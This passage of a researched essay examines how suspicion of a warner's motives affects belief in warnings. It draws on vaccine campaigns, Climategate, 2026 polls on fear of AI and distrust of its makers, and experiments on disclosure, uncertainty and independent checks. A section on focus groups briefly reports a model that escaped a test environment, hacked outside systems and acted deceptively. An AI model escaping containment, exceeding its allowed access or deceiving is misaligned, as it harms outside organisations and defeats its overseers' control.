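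In both campaigns, more people suspected officials of trying to avoid blame than of serving a hidden interest. Suspicion of hidden interests was more than twice as common for the vaccine as for the masks, perhaps because drug companies profited from the vaccine. The dispute over WHO's advisers had also been in the news the summer before the survey.

This difference can't explain much of the gap in compliance. Even if the additional 7% of respondents who saw ulterior interests behind the vaccine all refused it for that reason alone, they would account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two campaigns.

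Within each campaign, suspicion was more closely linked to compliance. Among people who thought the authorities wanted to protect the public, 28% said they had been vaccinated and 62% said they had collected a mask. Among those who saw either of the self-serving motives, 12% reported being vaccinated and 49% reported collecting a mask. The paper calls distrust a poor predictor of non-compliance. Distrust does little to explain why the two campaigns fared so differently, but suspicious people were less than half as likely as trusting ones to report being vaccinated. Some of them may have refused the vaccine for other reasons and decided afterwards that the ministry had bad motives.

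Even people who distrusted the motives behind the masks were much more likely to collect one than people who trusted the motives behind the vaccine were to get vaccinated. Three-quarters of respondents thought everyone should get a mask, while only 23% thought everyone should have the vaccine. Most of the rest thought vaccination should depend on a person's risk or be optional.

The reasons people gave for not complying support the same conclusion. Of the 1,555 who had not had the vaccine, 61% gave a reason based on their own judgement of the risks and benefits, such as not feeling in danger. Another 12% said they didn't believe in vaccines, and fewer than 4% said they didn't trust the authorities. Half of the people without a mask said they hadn't got round to getting one. People had more reason to ask whether they personally needed the vaccine, because it meant an immediate injection and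 possible side effects, while a mask could be stored until needed.

Suspicion of one campaign was only weakly related to suspicion of the other. About 59% of respondents gave the same kind of answer for both, compared with the 49% or so expected by chance. If general cynicism about government had produced most of the suspicion, the answers should have matched more often. This suggests that people partly judge each campaign separately, and that a ministry's loss of credibility doesn't necessarily spread to the army. A second campaign by the same ministry would be a better test.

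Respondents claimed much higher compliance than the official figures show. Some may have exaggerated to please the interviewer. People who follow official advice may also be more willing to answer surveys, so the survey may have missed many of the most suspicious people.

### Climate scientists and their motives

American pollsters have asked similar questions about climate scientists. Pew Research Center's *The Politics of Climate* (2016) draws on a survey of 1,534 adults, with a margin of error of four percentage points according to NCSE's *Polling climate and politics*. Pew's summary, *Conservative Republicans especially skeptical of climate scientists’ research and understanding*, reports what respondents thought influenced the scientists' findings.

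About half or more of conservative Republicans thought that scientists' career ambitions influenced the findings most of the time, and a similar share thought their political leanings did. Only a minority of each other political group thought so. Conservative Republicans were also more likely to say that the best available evidence rarely or never influenced the findings (35%, compared with 14% of other Republicans and 8% of Democrats).

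Many of these sceptics still wanted the scientists involved in policy. Among conservative Republicans, 45% had little or no trust in climate scientists' information, but 84% thought the scientists should have at least a minor role in climate policy. These figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% gave both answers.

The survey can't show whether suspicion of the scientists led people to reject their warnings, because the disbelief may have come first. Someone who already thinks climate change is exaggerated needs a reason why so many scientists say otherwise, and ambition is a convenient one.

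### Before and after Climategate

The "Climategate" affair offers a better test because it involved a real accusation against the scientists. In November 2009, someone released more than a thousand emails between climate scientists without permission, and critics said that some of them showed scientists manipulating or hiding data. Several inquiries later cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised their reluctance to share data.

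In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010. Americans' belief in global warming, their sense of its risks and their trust in scientists had all fallen significantly, and the researchers linked the declines in belief and trust to the Climategate scandal. The loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than other sources of information about global warming.

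Conservatives probably had more doubts to begin with, though Pew's survey can't confirm this because it came six years after the emails. If they did, then by Bayes' rule the emails should have affected them more. Suppose that emails like these are three times as likely to exist if the scientists are dishonest as if they are honest. Two readers who treat the evidence this way can still lose very different amounts of trust. One who thought there was a 30% chance of dishonesty should raise it to 56%, while one who thought there was a 2% chance should raise it only to 6%.

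The two groups may also have heard different accounts of climate science. In *An attack on science?*, Myers, Feldman and colleagues interviewed the same Americans more than once and concluded that using conservative media reduced people's trust in scientists, which in turn made them less certain that global warming was happening. Using other media had the opposite effect.

Another group of researchers doubts that Climategate did much harm. Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group reports in *Trust in Scientists* that the public's trust in scientists who study the environment did not change meaningfully. Jon Krosnick, who led that research, suggested that the weather was another reason for the fall in belief. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, he points out that 2008 was cooler and that 2009 had the fewest storms since 1997. People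 who already distrusted climate scientists took this as evidence that warming might have stopped.

According to Krosnick, distrust still weakened the warning's effect, but the distrust came before the scandal. People who didn't rely on scientists had to rely on what they could see for themselves, and a couple of cool years seemed to contradict the warning.

The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. If a fifth of the population lost 15 points of trust and nobody else changed, the national average would fall by only three points, which many surveys would miss. A recession also came between the surveys that Leiserowitz and colleagues compared, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the emails caused.

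More recent surveys show that opinions of climate scientists and belief in climate change can change separately. Pew Research Center's *Americans continue to have doubts about climate scientists' understanding of climate change* (2023) reports that the share of Americans who thought the scientists understood very well whether the climate was changing fell from 37% in 2021 to 32% in 2023. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans in Pew's May 2026 survey thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, a share that had hardly changed in a decade. The 2023 question was about competence rather than honesty, so these figures provide little evidence about the effect of suspected motives.

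### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, Politico published an online poll on AI of 2,064 American adults, conducted by the polling company Public First. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that the AI leaders who gave such warnings genuinely believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

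Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the poll doesn't quite show this. People can agree with a warning without having learned anything from it, and many may have worried about AI before any AI company warned them about it.

These figures also don't show that anyone both dismissed the warnings as marketing and feared the danger. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% did not, and all of the 26% who called the warnings marketing could be among them.

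Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, gives much better evidence that distrust and fear coexist. It found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so between 47% and 73% must have held both views.

But the two questions were about different things. A person might not trust Sam Altman with her medical records, or to put safety before profit, and still think he means his warnings about extinction. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders meant their warnings, while only 24% of Quinnipiac's trusted the leaders at least somewhat. If the two samples are comparable, at least about a quarter of Americans think AI leaders' warnings are sincere but don't trust the leaders themselves.

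A smaller poll shows a similar split in views of Elon Musk. Slingshot Strategies, a consultancy, recorded the spoken answers of 1,087 adults in the spring for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). It read out Musk's statements that AI was an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked if people trusted him to manage that risk. Many shared his concern, but most did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about. The consultancy didn't ask whether his warnings had changed anyone's mind.

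Concern is also a loose measure of belief. Of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll, 35% were only "somewhat concerned". People who put the chance of extinction at 2% and people who put it at 40% could both reasonably choose that answer.

### Why people may hold both views

People's fear of AI may come mostly from sources other than the companies. Researchers, journalists and politicians also give warnings, and science fiction has long made the danger familiar. Experts other than company leaders are concerned too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That report appeared in November, so it can't have influenced the September polls, but earlier expert warnings could have.

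The danger people fear most is also one they could easily have worked out for themselves. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Still, in another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

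AI companies issued several warnings during 2026, about extinction, hacking and jobs. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in Quinnipiac's March poll. This suggests that the warnings did not strongly influence opinion, but it is only weak evidence because many people may not connect extinction or hacking with their daily lives.

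A second possibility is that distrust of the companies directly makes people afraid of their products. An AI company can make its product more dangerous by being careless, whereas a forecaster's dishonesty doesn't affect the chance of a tornado.

In a survey, distrustful people's extra fear of a company's products can hide their loss of belief in its warnings. Suppose a heater owner who trusts the firm thinks there is a 5% chance her heater is dangerous. She takes a warning from the firm as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, so her estimate rises to 32%. Her neighbour thinks the firm cuts corners and starts at 20%. He also suspects it of wanting to sell replacements, so the likelihood ratio for him is only 2 and his estimate rises to 33%. A pollster who called them both the next day would conclude that distrust made no difference, although the warning raised her estimate by 27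 points and his by 13.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) fits this explanation. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Both changes were larger among adults under 30. In that group, the share who trusted businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

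But fear could equally have caused the distrust, or both could have a common cause. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%. Someone who can't find a first job and blames AI may come to dislike both the technology and the businesses that use it. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI rather than develop it.

The third possibility is that people believe the warnings because they seem to go against the companies' interests. Most firms say their products are safe, so an executive who says his product might kill everyone may seem unusually frank. If so, people would be more suspicious of reassurance than of warnings. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious of government and technology industry leaders who say AI will create prosperity for everyone.

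This explanation applies only to listeners who think a warning hurts the company, and the 26% who called the warnings marketing think the opposite. The explanation also shows why people might think the leaders are sincere, but not why they would think the leaders are right.

All three explanations could be partly true, and none of these polls can separate them. A pollster could start by asking people whether they had heard the companies' warnings. If those who hadn't were just as worried as those who had, the fear would have to come mostly from other sources. A better test would randomly assign people to read the same warning attributed to a company, to an independent scientist or to no one, and compare their estimates of the danger with those of people who read no warning.

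### The executives and the escaped model

Engagious, a communications firm, came close to this kind of comparison by accident while looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

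In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round in August, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped a closed test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and acted deceptively. Engagious took the three executives out of the script and described the incident instead, using Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the example. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the example had a sizable persuasive effect and that warnings about future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

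A break-in, unlike a prediction by Altman, is evidence that doesn't depend on his motives. Participants were still relying on the script's account of it, although they could have looked it up afterwards. The incident may also have persuaded people by making an AI company look careless, in which case distrust would have added to their fear.

The firm also tested a script by supporters of rapid AI development, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. Like Blue Rose Research's finding, this suggests that people doubt good news about AI at least as readily as bad news. However, the script may have been poor, since the firm thought many of the arguments were weak.

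The comparison between the two rounds has serious limits. The firm gives no group sizes or scores for the scripts, and focus groups are usually too small to represent all conservatives or liberals. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. The news had changed too, so the August participants may already have been more worried about AI. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

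The poll for Politico a month later suggests that conservatives nonetheless considered AI dangerous. Sixty percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. If most conservatives were as unmoved by the executives as the focus groups were, something else must have worried them. But Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came between the focus groups and the poll, so the executives' warnings may have become more convincing by then.

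Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They had other reasons, including concern about jobs, privacy and harm to children. People who aren't convinced by a company's warning may therefore still support the measures the company asks for.

In focus groups, Sharma, Traeger and colleagues (2021), in *I would not go to him*, showed 19 people in Sydney posters for hospital waiting rooms, which warned that unnecessary back scans could do harm. The first reactions were mostly negative, and one woman said the hospital was "just scaring people to get rid of people". Nobody had told her that a hospital might gain by doing fewer scans. The mistrust eased after participants discussed the subject and read a longer leaflet, although a researcher from the project led the discussion and may have influenced them.

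### Why a single survey cannot show erosion

Most of these polls are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answers once, so they don't measure whether people believe warnings less after coming to suspect the warner.

A single poll cannot show whether suspicion reduces belief in warnings or disbelief leads to suspicion. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in a poll say an AI company warns for profit, and that 10 of these 30 believe its latest warning, compared with 49 of the other 70. Belief is then 33% among the suspicious and 70% among the rest. If 21 of the 30 had believed such warnings a year earlier and 11 had since stopped, suspicion would have cut belief in this group by more than half. But the poll would give the same results if suspicion had not reduced belief at all, because only 10 of the 30 had ever believed the warnings and the other 20 had since decided that profit must be the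 reason for them.

Adjusting for age, education or politics doesn't solve this problem, because people of the same age and party can still differ in what they believed a year earlier. The Israeli survey has the same weakness, because its respondents explained the government's motives after they had decided whether to have the vaccine.

Repeating a survey with new people, as Gallup does, shows whether the average has moved but not who changed their minds, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the warnings of 2026 persuaded five million Americans and put off another five million, the overall result would stay the same.

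The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a *panel* survey, which questions the same people more than once. The 1,241 Americans in it answered questions about AI in February or March and again in June or July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, from 42% to 40%. But the correlation between individuals' answers in the two rounds was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people must have changed their answers, though some were probably unsure and might have answered differently the next day.

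Following the same people over time also gives a more precise measure of change. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared all the answers from each round, opposition to new local data centres had risen by 11.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.9 points. Among people who answered both times, it had risen by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

A panel can show whether the suspicion or the disbelief came first, but it can't fully establish the cause. People who hear that a company warned for profit may follow different news from those who don't, and they might have changed their minds anyway. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos came between Annenberg's two rounds. If the centre had asked people in both rounds why AI companies give warnings and whether they believed those warnings, it could have measured how the same people's views changed.

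## What has been tested for keeping warnings credible

An organisation that expects people to suspect its motives can change what it says, give something up, or let someone else check its claims. Researchers have tested versions of each remedy, but mostly on charity campaigns, official statistics and vaccine announcements, so applying the results to a warning from a source that people already suspect takes some guesswork.

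### Admitting that the warning is profitable

If the heater firm had said in its recall notice that the thermostat might start a fire and that it expected the recall to increase its sales of new heaters, the columnist would have had nothing to expose.

In 2003, the marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested how people judge companies that support good causes. They varied how obvious it was that the company would benefit and what the company said about its motives. People thought worst of the company when the benefit was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public. They thought less badly of it when it acknowledged the benefit. Coppock (2003) concludes that when good works benefit a company, its best strategy may be to say so.

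Suspicion did the most harm when people thought about the reasons for the company's behaviour before rating it. An admission should therefore help most when a journalist is likely to raise the question of motive anyway. Otherwise, the firm may be alerting owners to a coincidence they would have missed, as the busy shoppers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiment missed the reason for a salesperson's flattery.

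The experiment measured what people thought of a company, not whether they believed its warnings. A self-serving firm can also make the same admission without giving anything up. Suppose an owner thinks the heater firm is 69% likely to be self-serving, and that 60% of sincere firms but only 30% of self-serving ones would admit to profiting from a recall. An admission should lower her suspicion to 53%. The firm's next warning would then raise her estimate of the danger from 10% to 16%, compared with 13% without the admission. Once self-serving firms make the admission as often as sincere ones, it should no longer change her suspicion.

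### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Many professions require advisers to disclose payments and other ties that might bias them, so that listeners can discount the advice by the right amount. Virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest protects the person being advised. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from another participant who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew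 about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra $4, so disclosure left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Advisers expected the guessers to discount their advice, so they raised their figures to compensate. They also felt freer to mislead people who already knew about the conflict, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. A later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

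Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, offers an explanation for the guessers' mistake. A biased adviser's figure may influence listeners even when they know it is biased, as an obviously irrelevant number did in an earlier study. Participants added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the total as a year, and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The calculated year strongly influenced their answers. The dissertation also cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

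Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, later found that disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce trust in advice and still make people more likely to follow it. If a doctor mentions being paid by a treatment's maker, the patient may feel pressure to accept the treatment, because refusing could seem like accusing the doctor of corruption. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. Someone reading a recall notice at home can ignore it without offending anyone, so this problem probably affects doctors' advice more than public warnings.

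Disclosure does not backfire in every experiment, and in some, feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. So disclosure may be better at exposing a reporting bias, where the adviser misstates what they believe, than a knowledge bias, where the belief itself is skewed. An owner who learns that a safety engineer also designed the new heater might watch for lies but forget that the engineer could sincerely judge the old one too harshly.

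Notices about persuasive chatbots had more encouraging results, cutting the chatbots' influence by about half. The notices came from the researchers rather than the chatbots, which fits Sah's finding that disclosure works better when it comes from someone else. A chatbot also can't feel that disclosure gives it license to exaggerate, and these chatbots' instructions did not change when participants read the notice.

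Disclosure may be most useful before anyone gives advice. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein reported experiments in which advisers could refuse the payments that created a conflict. When advisers had to disclose conflicts, more of them refused the payments so they could truthfully report having none. If the World Health Organization had expected to publish its advisers' interests in 2009, it might have looked harder for experts without ties to drug companies.

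### Reporting bad news plainly

A self-serving source has little reason to volunteer facts that weaken its case, so listeners can reasonably treat such facts as a sign of honesty. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a plain description of a vaccine's good or bad features, while others read vague reassurance. According to *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns), the bad features included being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. The vague version called the vaccine "sufficiently effective", with "acceptable" side effects.

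Plainly stated bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An official who is vague about a vaccine's faults may therefore lose trust without persuading anyone to have it. These experiments did not test whether the gain in trust from plain bad news lasts until the official's next announcement, which it must do to help that announcement.

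A British trial in April 2021 compared persuasive and balanced messages about vaccination. The Communication Initiative reports that 2,928 adults each read one of three messages, one of which was adapted from a National Health Service page encouraging vaccination. The balanced approach set out risks as well as benefits, described the quality of the evidence and corrected likely misunderstandings. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found this approach no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A distrusted source would most need to reach this neutral or negative group.

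Sceptics also say they want fuller information. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% (265 people) said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and about 61% felt that key information was missing. Yet when participants ranked sample messages, they considered one that gave full figures for benefits and harms no more trustworthy than one that gave only the benefit, in a flattering form.

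Timing probably matters too. Sanofi reported bad news about its dengue vaccine after Filipino children had received it, and confidence in vaccines then fell sharply. In the experiments, by contrast, people heard the bad news before they had to decide.

For a warning, the equivalent of a vaccine's side effects is any fact that makes the danger look smaller. The heater firm might say that only three of the 40,000 cables it sold have overheated, and that none has started a fire. Some owners would then leave their heaters on, but the firm would have shown that it doesn't hide facts that weaken its case.

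### Stating uncertainty

A firm that says how unsure it is might look less competent at first, but it should have less to explain if it later proves wrong. Researchers have measured both effects.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that measured how much stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, some participants read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Others also read that the number could be anywhere from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effect across four experiments, in standard deviations.

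| | Uncertainty given as a range | Uncertainty described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore barely reduced the source's credibility, while a vague sentence reduced it somewhat. One reason may be that a range shows somebody has worked out how wrong the estimate could be. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't reduce credibility, but readers also didn't notice that the word meant the figure was uncertain.

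The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on jobs. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and others added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, similarly found in an international experiment with 10,519 people that giving a range for COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

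Two British experiments tested whether communicating uncertainty has a later benefit. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 people imagined hearing a government representative announce a new COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative said it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the other, they said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained why the figure wasn't more precise, and said only that restrictions might end. Everyone then learned that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

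The two announcements did equally well at first. After the disappointing news, trust in the representative and intention to be vaccinated each fell by about a third of a standard deviation more among people who had heard the confident version. Part of this difference may have come from the confident version's bigger promises rather than its precise figure. Still, admitting uncertainty seems to have reduced the losses even though the cautious version's range did not include the actual figure of 40%.

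In an experiment with 2,165 participants, Stedtnitz and colleagues varied only whether an estimate about a vaccine came with a range. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the estimate or willingness to have the vaccine. When the updated figures turned out worse than the estimate but still inside the range, people who had seen the range reacted less badly than people who had not. The researchers measured whether participants believed the figures and intended to have the vaccine, but not whether they trusted whoever gave the figures.

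Both experiments involved a reassuring announcement that proved too optimistic, rather than a false alarm. Batteux and colleagues cite research closer to real warnings. After hearing that a terrorist attack had occurred, people found forecasters more credible and blamed them less if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. In a study of geological forecasts, however, expressing uncertainty did not clearly affect forecasters' credibility after an unlikely event. The road-salt experiments described earlier found that people made better decisions about ordinary frost when they saw its probability.

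The heater firm could apply this by saying that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of its cables will overheat. If the true figure turns out to be 1 in 800, the firm will have been right, whereas a single estimate of 1 in 200 would have seemed exaggerated. The firm could also abuse this by giving a range so wide that no result could prove it wrong. None of these experiments tested an estimate from a company suspected of profiting from it, and people might see such a company's range as a way to avoid blame.

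Stated uncertainty also has to match the evidence. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although a large body of research had found none. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2026, in which 2,989 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccines and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics. Cornelia Betsch, a professor quoted by the University of Erfurt, said such messages must be consistent with the evidence, particularly where scientists broadly agree.

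The CDC's revised text was a kind of warning. It made readers more afraid of vaccines and also lowered their trust in the agency. People can therefore come to believe a warning while losing trust in its source, so an agency that checks only whether its warning worked may not notice the damage to its reputation.

### Giving something up

Any firm can say it cares about safety, even one that won't spend money on it. A sacrifice shows sincerity only if a self-serving firm would lose more by making it than it would gain by being believed, and a sincere firm would still find it worth making.

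Suppose the heater firm would earn £4 million from selling replacement cables if owners believed its warning. Spending £1 million on newspaper advertisements about the danger would be weak evidence that the firm was sincere, because a self-serving firm would still make £3 million. Giving the cables away would cost £2 million and earn nothing, so a self-serving firm would have no reason to do it. A firm that sincerely expected to pay £10 million in compensation for fires caused by the old cables would give the new ones away.

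Suppose free replacements left self-serving firms no more likely than sincere ones to raise a false alarm. A warning would then raise the owner's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%, however much she distrusted the firm. Removing the profit from a warning may therefore work better than adding an expensive gesture. The owner still needs to know how much the firm is giving up and whether it benefits in some other way, such as by offering a free cable that fits only its new heater.

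Product recalls show another way people can interpret a sacrifice. In a 2009 paper, the marketing researchers Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu studied how the stock market reacted to recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. When firms had responded proactively to complaints, recalls reduced their market value more than when firms had been more passive, regardless of the type of firm or product. The researchers suggest that investors took a proactive recall as a sign that the problem was so serious the firm had no choice.

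If a prompt recall costs a firm more, an insincere firm has less reason to imitate one, and customers should find it more convincing. The study can't show whether customers do, because investors were estimating the firm's losses, not judging its honesty. Firms may also have acted fastest when their products were most dangerous, in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Observers may also see a sacrifice as publicity, as happened when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. The restriction would have been more convincing if it had lasted longer or brought the company less attention. People who leave AI companies and give up valuable shares are harder to accuse of marketing.

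Changing one's own behaviour can also be a sacrifice, and it seemed to restore the credibility of climate advisers who had wasted energy. A sacrifice is less convincing if the source had another reason to make it, as when Purdue gave up a product that it had already replaced with a patented version. If a firm would have done the same thing had there been no danger, its sacrifice is not evidence of danger.

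### Asking someone else to check

In the worked example, a consumer group's own tests restored much of the belief that suspicion of the heater firm had removed. Independent confirmation works because listeners can rely on another source's evidence instead of judging the firm's motives, so the firm doesn't have to persuade them that it is honest.

Two sets of experiments are relevant to this remedy, although neither tested it on a warning from a distrusted company. Cain and colleagues showed that people discount biased advice too little, then found that people did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. Listeners who know about a conflict of interest can tell that an estimate may be wrong, and seeing an unbiased estimate also lets them judge roughly how wrong it is.

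The second test was much larger. In 2024, Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment on 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's impressions of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation. It raised their own belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase their support for public action. It worked better among people with less trust in climate scientists, who also tended to start with less accurate impressions. Agreement among many sources may therefore influence some people who would dismiss any one of them, though only slightly.

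Confirmation by a second source fails when that source isn't independent. Critics said this was true of the committee that reviewed the World Health Organization's handling of swine flu. A company has the same problem if it asks five laboratories for tests and publishes only the most alarming result, even if all five are honest. It would do better to let an outsider choose the laboratory and to promise in advance to publish the result, whatever it is.

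Secrecy is another obstacle to keeping warnings credible. When OpenAI and Anthropic withheld details of the weaknesses they had found in encryption, confirmation from British and American agencies was a reasonable substitute, except for people who distrusted those agencies too.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A source that decides case by case when to warn can choose the moment that suits it. The heater firm could instead publish a rule, such as warning customers whenever more than 1 in 1,000 cables overheat in a standard test, and let an auditor check whether it followed the rule. A recall just before a product launch would then look less suspicious, because owners could see that the same result would have triggered a recall in any other month.

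Such a rule would also help people notice when the firm stayed quiet about a safe product, which should make them less suspicious. If the firm published every test result, including those below the threshold, owners could see how often it could have alarmed them but didn't.

Support for fixed rules comes mostly from reasoning like this and from cases where a rule seemed to change. When the World Health Organization quietly edited its online description of a pandemic, critics suspected that it had made one easier to declare. If it had explained the edit at the time, critics would have found it much harder to present as a plot.

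Psychologists have tested something similar on their own field, which lost credibility when many of its published findings failed to hold up in repeat experiments. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich told people about these failures and then tried several ways to restore trust. Trust did not clearly recover when they explained that psychologists had become more transparent, or when they reported that the field's findings now held up better, though the experiments could have missed small effects. A firm that adopts a strict rule after a scandal should probably not expect to regain its customers' trust soon.

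A published rule also creates new risks. A danger may fall outside the rule, as when a cable passes the standard test but fails in damp bathrooms. The firm must then either ignore its own rule or stay silent about the danger. The firm may also find the rule too expensive to keep. AI companies that promised to pause in certain circumstances and then weakened the promise gave critics written evidence against them that would not have existed without the promise.

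### Why more trust may not mean more action

Even a remedy that restores credibility may have little effect on what people do. In their review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, Lee and Albarracín (2025) conclude that attempts to make health authorities more trustworthy have minimal effects on behaviour, if any, even when trust rises. Their source is a 2023 meta-analysis that Albarracín also worked on. It is unpublished, so other researchers can't easily check which studies it included.

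The conclusion fits a broader pattern of weak links between belief and action. The average correlation between the two is only 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. If half of all heater owners believed a warning and half unplugged their heaters, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58% of believers unplugged them, compared with 42% of the others. That difference could prevent many fires, but about four in ten believers would still leave their heaters plugged in.

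Beliefs about the consequences of something correlated more strongly with behaviour (0.30 on average) than beliefs about what something is like (0.12). Lee and Albarracín think this is because acting on a belief about consequences takes fewer steps of reasoning. An owner who believes that her heater's cable could set fire to her curtains can go almost directly to unplugging it. If she believes only that the firm is honest, she must also remember the warning, apply it to her own heater and decide that the risk justifies unplugging it.

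Making an action easier usually works better. In the same review, giving people access to what they need had large effects on behaviour, and habits and social support had medium ones. The heater firm might therefore prevent more fires by sending every owner a free cable than by spending the same money on its reputation. It would then also no longer profit from the warning.

The finding seems to conflict with the natural experiments, in which parents in Pakistan and Black men in Alabama appeared to avoid health care after learning of a deception. But a campaign to improve an agency's image is much weaker than the news that health workers have deceived people like you. Losing trust may also change behaviour more than gaining it. Someone who trusts her doctor but hasn't booked an appointment probably has some other reason, which more trust won't remove. The review is therefore better evidence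 against spending money to raise trust than against trying not to lose it.

Greater trust is not always good for listeners. Lee and Albarracín cite research in which people who trusted science were more likely to believe false claims that came with a scientist's name. A self-serving firm could use most of the remedies in this section to make a false warning more convincing. Remedies that also make false warnings harder to give, such as free replacements and outside tests, are the safest for the public.

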